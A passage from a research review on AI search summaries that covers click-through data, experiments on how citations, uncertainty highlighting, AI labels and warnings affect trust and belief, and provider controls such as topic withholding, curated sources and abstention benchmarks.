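A citation can expose a mistake in an AI answer only if somebody opens it, and Google users seldom do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an Overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

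At that rate, almost nobody catches the errors. In the 2026 audit of AI Overviews, 58% contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. Out of 1,000 visits, about 580 would be to a faulty Overview. If people click as rarely on faulty Overviews as on sound ones, they would open a cited page in only about six of those 580 visits.

The 1% is approximate. Pew's researchers knew which addresses people visited but not what was on their screens, so they ran the same searches again in April and recorded up to three links from each Overview. They counted a click if the next address a person visited matched one of those links. This method misses clicks on a fourth or fifth source, but it credits the Overview with every click on a link that appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results.

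Many people may not read far enough to see every citation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a study of 70 users in which 88% expanded a shortened Overview, but the median user scrolled through only 30% of it.

Google rejected Pew's findings. According to PPC Land, the company said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", and that Google had seen no significant drop in overall traffic to websites. Part of the objection is reasonable, because Overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and someone who asks a quick question may never have meant to visit a website.

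Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They used the same data but accounted for each person's habits, the length of the search and whether it was phrased as a question. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when an Overview appeared, though the gap was narrower for longer searches. But a search's length and phrasing are only a rough guide to what the person wanted from it.

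### What happens when the Overviews disappear

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension deleted every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group used Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

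When Google produced an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people whose Overview had been deleted. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revised the drop in clicks to 39.8%.

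The experiment resolves Google's objection about the choice of searches, at least for desktop users. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how quickly they left, which casts doubt on Google's claim that people who do click after an Overview are more engaged.

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking, though. Someone who opens a page about dandelions because the results page doesn't answer their question is looking for an answer, not verifying one. Many searches ended without a click before Overviews existed, and more than half did in this experiment even when the extension had deleted the Overview. Clicks on links inside the Overviews are the most relevant to checking, and they made up about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means all clicks on searches with an Overview, that is about three per hundred searches, which is more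 than Pew found but still very few.

People who saw Overviews were no more satisfied with Google, and didn't find information better or easier to get. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that Overviews divert traffic without improving users' experience. But the survey asked only for general impressions, and people who don't notice that a feature is gone may also not notice that it was saving them a few seconds.

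The Overview seemed to reduce clicks only when it was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time. In that position, people clicked 0.32 times per search with it and 0.60 times without it. Google decides where to put an Overview, so the searches with a lower one may also have been of a different kind.

A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches by people using ordinary Google. But many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

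The effect on a whole website can be much smaller than the effect on a single search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 5%, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the measure they used. Their data also include other search engines, readers in countries without Overviews and searches that never produced one, which would all make the average loss smaller.

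### Readers who did click

People click on citations far more often in some settings than in others. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 people who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, while others saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles.

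With the AI answer, clicks on cited articles rose by 14 percentage points as a share of searches, while clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 points. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each opened about 6% more articles in total.

The contrast with Google's 1% is probably due largely to why people were searching. Someone who searches a newspaper's website has already chosen the publisher and may want to read an article, whereas many people who search Google just want a fact. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for more detail, to verify something or to fill a gap in the answer, and their data can't separate these reasons. The 14 points are therefore an upper limit on how much checking the citations prompted.

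### The same text with and without references

Clicks don't show how much people trust an answer they leave unchecked. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 American adults to rate nine answers that Google's AI had written to questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They ran the preregistered experiment in March and April 2024 and randomly assigned participants to six groups. All the groups read the same text, but its appearance or the information shown with it varied between groups.

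One group saw the AI answer without links. Another saw the same answer in the box that Google uses to quote a website in ordinary search, with a statement that AI had not created it. Each of the other four groups saw the AI answer with one addition. People rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average of these five ratings was their trust score. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

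| Difference from the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours marking uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

These effects are small. References raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The evidence for some of the effects is also weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats the nine ratings from each person as if they were largely independent. Li and Aral also reshuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such differences. In this test, the gap in trust between AI and ordinary search was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so their headline finding that people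 trust AI search less is doubtful. The gap in willingness to share was still significant (p = 0.024), as was the effect of references on trust (p = 0.03).

For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. The result is precise enough to make it unlikely that one bad link cancels the benefit of having references. But readers had to click the bad link to discover the problem, and the other links still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were fake.

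The researchers did not change the other two answers because Google's AI had already made mistakes in them. The answer about fighting inflation recommended measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The references still significantly raised people's trust in that answer, although the source's title alone revealed the error.

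References made people spend about six seconds longer on each answer and click about 0.3 more times. The count includes every click on the page, even those on the rating questions, so it is unclear how many were on links. At most, people opened about one extra link for every three answers. They were also paid to judge the answers, and the difference shrank as they worked through the nine questions.

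### Was it uncertainty that lowered trust?

In the group with coloured text, statements were green if Google had found similar content on the web and orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral conclude that this highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low.

The design can't fully support that conclusion, because nobody saw answers with only green highlighting. People saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange warnings, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less. If between a third and a half of the answers were orange-only, the average loss of 0.16 implies that using both colours changed trust by between −0.04 and +0.01. Almost all of the loss would then come from the orange-only answers.

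The loss of trust may also have been reasonable. The researchers highlighted claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, and they told people what the colour meant, so a reader who then trusted the answer less had understood the warning. An experiment would have to measure trust in true and false statements separately to show whether highlighting improves judgement. Other ways of showing uncertainty may have different effects.

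### Real links, random links and no links

People may treat citations differently when they ask their own questions. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each put about ten questions of their choice to a chatbot that used GPT-4. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers' software added these after the model had written an answer, by searching Google for pages that matched it. For some participants, the software instead attached random links from other people's questions.

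Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. A single citation seems to add most of the credibility that citations can add, at least when readers see the links only as small numbers.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, though by less than relevant ones did. In their main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which leaves it only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. With groups of this size, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

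The lower trust in random citations is also puzzling, because people could see the web address only by moving the mouse over the citation number, and they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If all of the 0.27-point loss came from those answers, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly three points. It fell much less, since answers with random citations that people had checked still averaged 7.55. Part of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. As in the other experiment, the analysis treats repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

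The 10% is also a generous measure of checking, because it counts moving the mouse over a citation number to reveal an address. The researchers did not record whether anyone opened the page. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 looked at an address at least once. The share was 58% among people shown five citations and 25% among those shown one, although this may partly be because people are more likely to move the mouse over a number by accident when there are five.

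People trusted the answers they checked less than the others. The researchers interpret this as doubt leading people to check, which fits a philosophical account of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. What people saw when they checked could also have made them more doubtful. But people who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less, which counts against this second explanation. Either they didn't notice that the cited address was unrelated to their question, or they didn't blame the chatbot for it.

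### Summaries that change minds

Neither experiment measured whether people's views on the subject changed. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each person looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results, listed in random order, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

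Most people also saw an AI Overview of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the twelve results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. For example, the summary of raw milk's benefits said the milk could help people who are lactose intolerant and might protect children against asthma. A control group saw the same twelve results without a summary.

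The summaries shifted people's attitudes in the direction each summary favoured. On a scale from 1 to 6, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group after a summary of benefits and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of harms, with each effect about a quarter of a standard deviation. The control group had the same information available in the list below, so the summaries had this effect by selecting, emphasising and repeating facts, without adding any.

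Summaries at the top of the page had a larger effect on attitudes than those in the middle. Judging by the averages, attitudes about harms shifted by roughly 0.5 points with the summary at the top and 0.3 with it in the middle. For benefits, the shifts were roughly 0.45 and 0.3, though the difference between positions was not statistically significant for benefits alone. The researchers assigned positions at random, which Google does not do with real Overviews, so this is better evidence that position itself matters. But summaries in the middle still had an effect, so moving Overviews down the page would probably not remove their influence.

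The effects on what people planned to do were less consistent. A summary of harms lowered people's stated intention to consume the product by 0.35 points, while a summary of benefits had no significant effect. Support for public policies followed the same pattern. The position of the summary did not significantly affect either intentions or policy support.

People who were less familiar with a subject were more easily swayed by summaries of benefits, as were people who trusted AI more in general. Familiarity made a less consistent difference to how much summaries of harms swayed people. But the researchers asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, so the page may have affected their answers.

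Real Overviews are not usually written to present one side, so the experiment shows what a slanted summary can do rather than what a typical one does. Participants couldn't click the results, and the web addresses were invented, so they couldn't check the sources or recognise a familiar publisher. Being able to do so might have reduced the effect. The researchers measured attitudes right after participants saw the page, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

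### Trust, belief and action can come apart

People often use the word "trust" for all of these results, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Stated trust | Views on the subject | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Not measured | Not measured | Clicks and ends of sessions |
| Agarwal and Sen | Trust in AI information generally | Not measured | Clicks, searches and time on websites |
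| Lee and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Clicks, searches and articles opened |
| Li and Aral | Ratings of each answer | Not measured | Clicks and time on the page |
| Ding and colleagues | One rating of each answer | Not measured | Moving the mouse over a citation |
| Xu, Dash and colleagues | Trust in the summary | Attitudes and policy support | Intentions only |

Li and Aral also measured willingness to share an answer, which is an intention too. People who say they would send an answer to a friend may never do so, just as people who say they would drink raw milk may never buy any.

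One of the three often changes without the others. In the search-page experiment, moving the summary to the top changed people's attitudes more but didn't make them trust the summary more. When Agarwal and Sen removed Overviews for two weeks, people clicked on far more websites, but their trust in AI information stayed about the same. An answer can influence people without their rating it as more trustworthy, so a company that measures only trust ratings could miss the influence.

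Trust ratings also poorly predict who will check. In Li and Aral's data, each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, out of nearly a minute, and trust ratings explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time spent.

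## Which ways of showing sources and AI authorship help readers?

A good display of sources would make readers more likely to reject wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. Trust ratings can't show whether a display does this, because a display can raise them by making readers trust every answer, including the wrong ones. A few experiments have measured whether readers catch errors, and the results depend heavily on the display's design.

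"Provenance" can mean where a claim came from or whether AI wrote the text. A reader who learns that a model wrote the Clovarin answer still doesn't know that the warning about bees came from a 2023 agency notice.

### Bringing the evidence closer to the claim

A separate link for each claim in an answer shows readers which page is supposed to support it. But *LAQuer* (2025) points out that a citation for a long passage makes readers look through irrelevant material, while one for a few words may leave out context they need. It proposes letting readers select any words in an answer and look up the source of just those words.

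Even with a precise link, the reader has to find the right passage on the page. Some systems therefore show the passage beside the claim, which should help most when a page is on topic but doesn't support the claim. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) presents a system that highlights the matching passage in the original when a reader points at a phrase in an AI summary. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) describes a simpler version, which numbers the source's sentences and adds those numbers to the answer.

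A model usually chooses the highlighted passages, and it makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 159 links from Kambhamettu and colleagues' system and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents a system whose citations unfold into excerpts from the source. That system recognised 73.5% of the excerpts that a human judge considered supporting. Highlighting a passage also doesn't prove that the model used it. Kambhamettu and colleagues' system, for example, looks for the match after it has written the summary.

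### Do readers catch more errors?

Kambhamettu and colleagues had 20 people answer questions about patients' medical notes with the help of GPT-4 summaries, some of which contained real errors. Each person had the phrase links for half of the questions.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary source links. Participants (308 people) saw hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with an AI's answer. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged AI solutions to arithmetic and reading problems. Some of the solutions had coloured highlights that matched each fact to the same fact in the question.

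The table shows how often people were right without and with each display. The source-link figures are for answers that came with an explanation, as most AI answers do.

| Display | People were right when the AI was wrong | People were right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase links to the original text | 12.5% → 70% | 75% → 90% |
| Source links below the answer | 17.2% → 23.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |
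| Coloured highlights | 72.2% → 54.8% | 78.8% → 84.5% |

The phrase links did best and also helped people answer faster, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each person had one short medical note next to its summary, and the researchers chose questions that required noticing where the two disagreed. Someone checking a claim against ten long web pages would have much more to read. The rise from 12.5% to 70% comes from about 40 answers with the links and 40 without. The improvement on error-free summaries, from 75% to 90%, was small enough to be due to chance.

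Source links helped much less. People still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement to 76.9%, about the same as when people saw only the answer.

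The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which people can't count on elsewhere. People opened at least one source for only 22% to 28% of the answers. When answers included an explanation, adding sources increased the time people took by about 13 seconds for right answers and 23 seconds for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that people spent the extra time resolving conflicts between the answer and its sources.

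The coloured highlights saved time, cutting the average from 62 seconds to 47, but made people worse at noticing errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of right answers, the highlights increase the number of correct judgments when

5.7p > 17.4(1 − p), or p > 75%.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, people judging 1,000 of its answers would accept about 51 more right ones and miss about 17 more wrong ones. In medicine, for example, the missed errors could easily matter more than the additional right answers accepted.

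These highlights pointed to facts in the question, not web sources, so the result may not apply to citations. One possible reason the result differs from that for phrase links is that a link to the original can take readers to a passage that contradicts the summary. The colours showed only that the solution had used the facts in the question, which a faulty solution can do too.

### More caution, same edits

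A more detailed display can make people more cautious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits both an AI answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims. It shows which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. The researchers compared it with an ordinary interface that showed the source text when people clicked on a citation.

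Twenty-six NASA researchers used both interfaces to edit AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface (3.68 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.22). But they kept about as much of the AI's text (0.75, compared with 0.73, where 1 means no changes). They also found the detailed interface harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it may have left people less time to edit.

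The study measured how much people edited, but not whether they corrected the mistakes. Someone could rewrite the whole draft and still leave a crucial number wrong, since correcting that number alone would hardly change the score.

Łajewska and Balog came closer to measuring good judgement by asking people which of two answers they trusted more. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with explanations for the same pairs. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons when individual statements were linked to their sources, in 23 when they saw a list of supporting passages, and in 19 when they saw notes on missing aspects of the topic.

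The effect is large, but the explanations nearly identified the worse answer for participants, with explicit statements that it had no traceable origin or might have missed important points. A real system would first have to detect these problems, and even the best detector of claims made from memory was not reliable enough. The sample was also small, with only 21 participants, and the six who completed every task made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

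### Choosing evidence first and deleting weak claims

The better answers in Łajewska and Balog's user study came from GINGER, a system that extracts short pieces of information from the retrieved documents and then writes the answer from them. This should make post-rationalised citations less likely, because the system doesn't have to find a source for a claim it has already written. It also requires no extra work from readers. But the study compared good answers with deliberately limited ones, so it doesn't show how much choosing the evidence first contributed.

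A system can also check its claims before anyone reads them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a method that splits an answer into atomic claims, scores each for factual support, and deletes those that score too low. The system sets its cut-off using practice questions whose claims have already been labelled true or false. For each practice question, it finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. It then ranks these cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

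(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where n is the number of practice questions and α is the error rate the provider will accept. With 99 practice questions and an accepted error rate of 10%, the system uses the 90th cut-off. If new questions resemble the practice ones, then

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

An empty answer satisfies this guarantee because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often left answers empty or too vague to be useful. The guarantee also failed when new questions differed from the practice questions or when distracting material was included. Small entailment checkers did the checking as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

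Readers of a filtered answer have less to read, but they lose some true claims and may not know that anything is missing. The filter can't replace a deleted claim with a better one. If it scores claims against the retrieved pages, it also lets through errors from those pages and can't identify which claims came from the model's memory. Chen and colleagues didn't test the filtered answers on readers.

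### Marking disagreement, source type and date

Hossain and colleagues argue that systems should distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence and show users the uncertainty. Telling readers that the beekeeper and the pesticide agency disagree about Clovarin is more useful than a general warning that the answer may be wrong.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind. The researchers showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict and two documents they could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of where the evidence agreed or conflicted, another read an ordinary justification of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty.

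People used the wrong verdicts 32% of the time with the explanation of conflicts, 39% with the ordinary justification and 36% with neither. Chance could explain these differences. Some people found the explanations of conflicts confusing, so clearer ones might do better.

However, 64% of people overall opened both documents for every claim, far more than usually follow links. The documents were one click away and participants were doing a paid fact-checking task, so ordinary readers would probably open fewer. Explanations seemed to replace some reading of the documents. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, and 55% or 57% of the time with one.

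Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have caught without them. People could use a verdict or choose to do more research, and they also declined to use 27% of the correct verdicts.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources. Participants complained and tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language, and especially from whether it contained statistics. A false claim with numbers in it could easily seem reliable to them. Showing who published a page and when would take only a few words and would help with outdated pages, jokes and marketing. The experiment shows that readers want this information, but it doesn't test whether having it improves their judgement.

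The information also has to be right, as Meta AI's false credit to *Le Point* shows. *Attribution Gradients* reports a related problem with labels for kinds of evidence. The human judge found original data or results in only 36.4% of the excerpts that the system had classified as first-hand supporting evidence.

### Watermarks and signed records

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and calculate

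z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4),

where n is the number of tokens and g is the number from the favoured half. A text of 200 tokens would have about 100 favoured tokens by chance. If it has 130, z is about 4.2, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. Short texts give weaker evidence, and rewording can remove the pattern. Text from a model without a watermark has no pattern to find.

A signed content record is attached to a file and can state which person or program made it, when, and what edits followed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard. A digital signature shows who issued the record, and a fingerprint of the file's contents reveals later changes. These records work best for images, video and audio, because text usually loses its record when someone copies and pastes it.

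Neither watermarks nor signatures check facts. The misleading Clovarin answer and the careful version could carry the same watermark and equally valid signatures. The watermark would show that a particular company's model probably wrote the words, but not whether the information came from the agency's notice, the beekeeper's post or the model's memory. A signed record could in principle list the pages a system retrieved, but it would not show which page a claim came from. These methods may be more useful for identifying AI-written pages before a search system treats them as independent evidence.

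### Labels that move belief the wrong way, or not at all

People usually learn about AI authorship from a visible label, which some laws now require. Lin and Zhang tested whether such labels help readers tell true science posts from false ones in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. In spring 2024, they showed 433 people in China eight posts written by GPT-4 about food safety and disease prevention, four accurate and four false. A random selection of the posts carried a red notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI".

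The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. The rise for false posts was about 0.7 points if the paper's other main coefficient measures how the label's effect differed between true and false posts. Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps false claims that look factual, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which hurts accurate ones.

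The results may have another explanation, because the researchers chose accurate posts that had scored above 3.5 for credibility in an earlier test and false ones that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label simply made people less sure of their judgement, ratings of both kinds would move towards the middle, giving much the same results. Either way, the label made it harder to tell true posts from false ones. The label lowered ratings of accurate posts more among people with more negative attitudes towards AI. It also raised their ratings of false posts less, but on only one of the two topics.

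Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes in opinion instead. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policy issues, such as salaries for college athletes. They labeled the message as coming from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that the study later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*.

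The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. So if the label reduced persuasion at all, it probably did so by less than two points. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Most people noticed and believed the label, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label.

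Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the messages, so they didn't test whether a label protects people from false messages. The words "expert AI model" may also have sounded more impressive than an ordinary label would. Some other experiments have found that labels make a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. But people may call an argument weak and still change their minds because of it.

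### Warnings before and corrections after

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested labels, warnings and corrections on a misleading article. Across two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read an article generated by ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated statements about the subject and how much they trusted AI-generated information. A control group read a text without the misleading arguments.

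The article influenced people's views whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no significant effect on people's views or their trust in AI. A 174-word warning shown beforehand, which explained why AI text can be biased or invented, lowered trust in AI but didn't reduce the article's influence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite other research in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen reduced reliance on AI, so placement may matter.

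For the second experiment, the researchers wrote a longer warning and added a debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The published test statistics give a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence each text removed.

| Added text | Length | Share of influence removed |
|---|---|---|
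| Warning before the article | 301 words | 30% |
| Debunking after the article | 77 words | 43% |
| Both | 378 words | 76% |

The warning alone had no statistically significant effect (p = .071), and chance could also explain the difference between the warning and the debunking. Combining the two worked better than either one alone, and the best estimate is that about a quarter of the article's influence remained. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the influence, because the views of readers who received both did not differ significantly from the control group's, but the experiment was too small to rule out a remaining influence of that size.

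At 240 words a minute, the warning takes about 75 seconds to read, the debunking about 20, and the article about 90. Few people would read a warning that long before every answer. The warning also lowered trust in AI-generated information in general, and the experiments did not test it before an accurate AI article on the same subject, so how much it reduces belief in true answers is unknown. The debunking was shorter and worked at least as well, but somebody first had to know that the article was misleading.

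## What can providers and regulators control before an answer is shown?

A provider can stop some misleading answers before they reach readers. It can withhold answers on some subjects, limit which pages its system uses, train the model to output "I don't know" when it lacks the information to answer, and ban customers who use the model to deceive people. Each of these controls also blocks some good answers.

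### Withholding answers by topic

Google decides search by search whether to show an AI Overview. According to company statements that Xu and colleagues quote, it shows one when AI adds something to the ordinary results and when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It holds back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Google doesn't publish the list of topics or the level of confidence it requires, so researchers have to infer the rules from which searches show an Overview.

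In the spring 2026 audit, 13.7% of all trending searches and 64.7% of questions produced an Overview. The rate was 84.3% for searches that began with "how" and 47.9% for "who". By topic, it ranged from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure to 3.5% for beauty and fashion. Politics (7.5%) and law and government (9.6%) were below the overall rate, but health, also a sensitive subject, was well above it at 26.6%.

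Xu and colleagues consider the low rate for politics consistent with Google's stated caution, but it may also reflect the length of political searches. Overviews appeared for only 3.4% of two-word searches, and many trending political searches are probably just a politician's name. The topic rates don't account for search length. Google also doesn't seem to limit Overviews for every developing story, since the overall rate rose to 32.1% on 2 April, the day the Artemis II Moon mission launched.

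Blocking sensitive topics would do little to reduce the number of unsupported claims. Politics and health together made up 3.1% of the Overviews, and their cited pages supported a larger share of claims than average. Removing them would have slightly raised the overall share of unsupported claims. Mistakes about vaccines can do more harm than mistakes about films, which is a better argument for caution. Google may also have withheld the political answers it was least sure of, in which case those it showed were better than those it suppressed.

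How much over-blocking harms readers depends on what they see instead. In NPR's test of state-backed falsehoods, ordinary links failed less often than the AI summaries above them, so some readers would have been better off without a summary. But readers can't tell why an Overview is missing. For seven searches, the code of the results page contained a hidden message that an Overview was not available. Xu and colleagues want Google to publish clearer rules and performance targets for each topic, and to make independent audits easier.

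### Restricting the sources

A provider can have its system answer only from pages that experts have approved, instead of searching the open web. Einarsson and colleagues compared the two approaches for Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing for a referendum, planned for 29 August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

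The researchers used AI to write 287 questions that reflected the public debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice. For one answer, the models used an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. For the other, they searched the web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, some more than once, and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

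| | Curated archive | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| At least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but archive articles only as outdated. They flagged about 10% of the web citations, and 87 of the 110 flags were for untrustworthiness.

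When the archive version failed to answer, it usually reported that the archive didn't contain enough information. That is much safer than a wrong answer, but many questions that people are likely to ask went unanswered. Of 179 questions that reviewers checked in both versions, web search alone answered 82 and the archive version alone answered eight. The archive was 13 years old, and many of the questions were about 2026, so a regularly updated collection would presumably cover far more.

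The archive version's answers look better when the comparison leaves out unanswered questions, but the two sets of answers then cover different questions. The archive version may have answered mainly the easier ones, such as those about history or long-standing EU rules.

Bad sources were hard to spot from the answers themselves. Reviewers thought 73% of the web answers with a flagged source read well, compared with 83% of those without one. They judged 84% of the answers with a flagged source to be free of invented claims, compared with 92% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency gives no sign of whether the sources are sound. But only 65 answers had a flagged source, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

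Telling a model which sites to prefer is a much weaker control than restricting what it can read. In a separate test of the web version, 21% of citations went to trusted sites when the model's instructions listed those sites, compared with 12% when they didn't. Even with the list, about four in five citations went elsewhere. A provider that wants a firm restriction probably has to build it into the search software.

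Small changes to the set-up can also alter which sources a system cites. The original web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The separate test used the same model and questions, with almost identical instructions, but its answers cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The main differences from the original test were the format in which the model listed its sources and a gap of a few days. An audit of a system's sources may therefore be out of date after a minor update.

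The strongest objection to approved lists is that they give hidden editorial power to whoever maintains them. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance. Even if they had good reasons, a public service that excluded the broadcaster during an EU referendum would remove a voice from one side of the debate. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people could see their reviewers as pro-EU. They prefer showing readers the sources, having independent experts rate them, or letting users choose which sites a system may search. The last option avoids a central censor, but it lets people limit searches to sites that match their views.

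### Getting a model to admit ignorance

A model can also decline to answer when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this by the company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 hard questions with short, exact answers, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models got no documents or search tools, so retrieval was off and they had to rely on parametric memory. Their instructions were to answer only if confident. Another model then graded each response, and the researchers calculated

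guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

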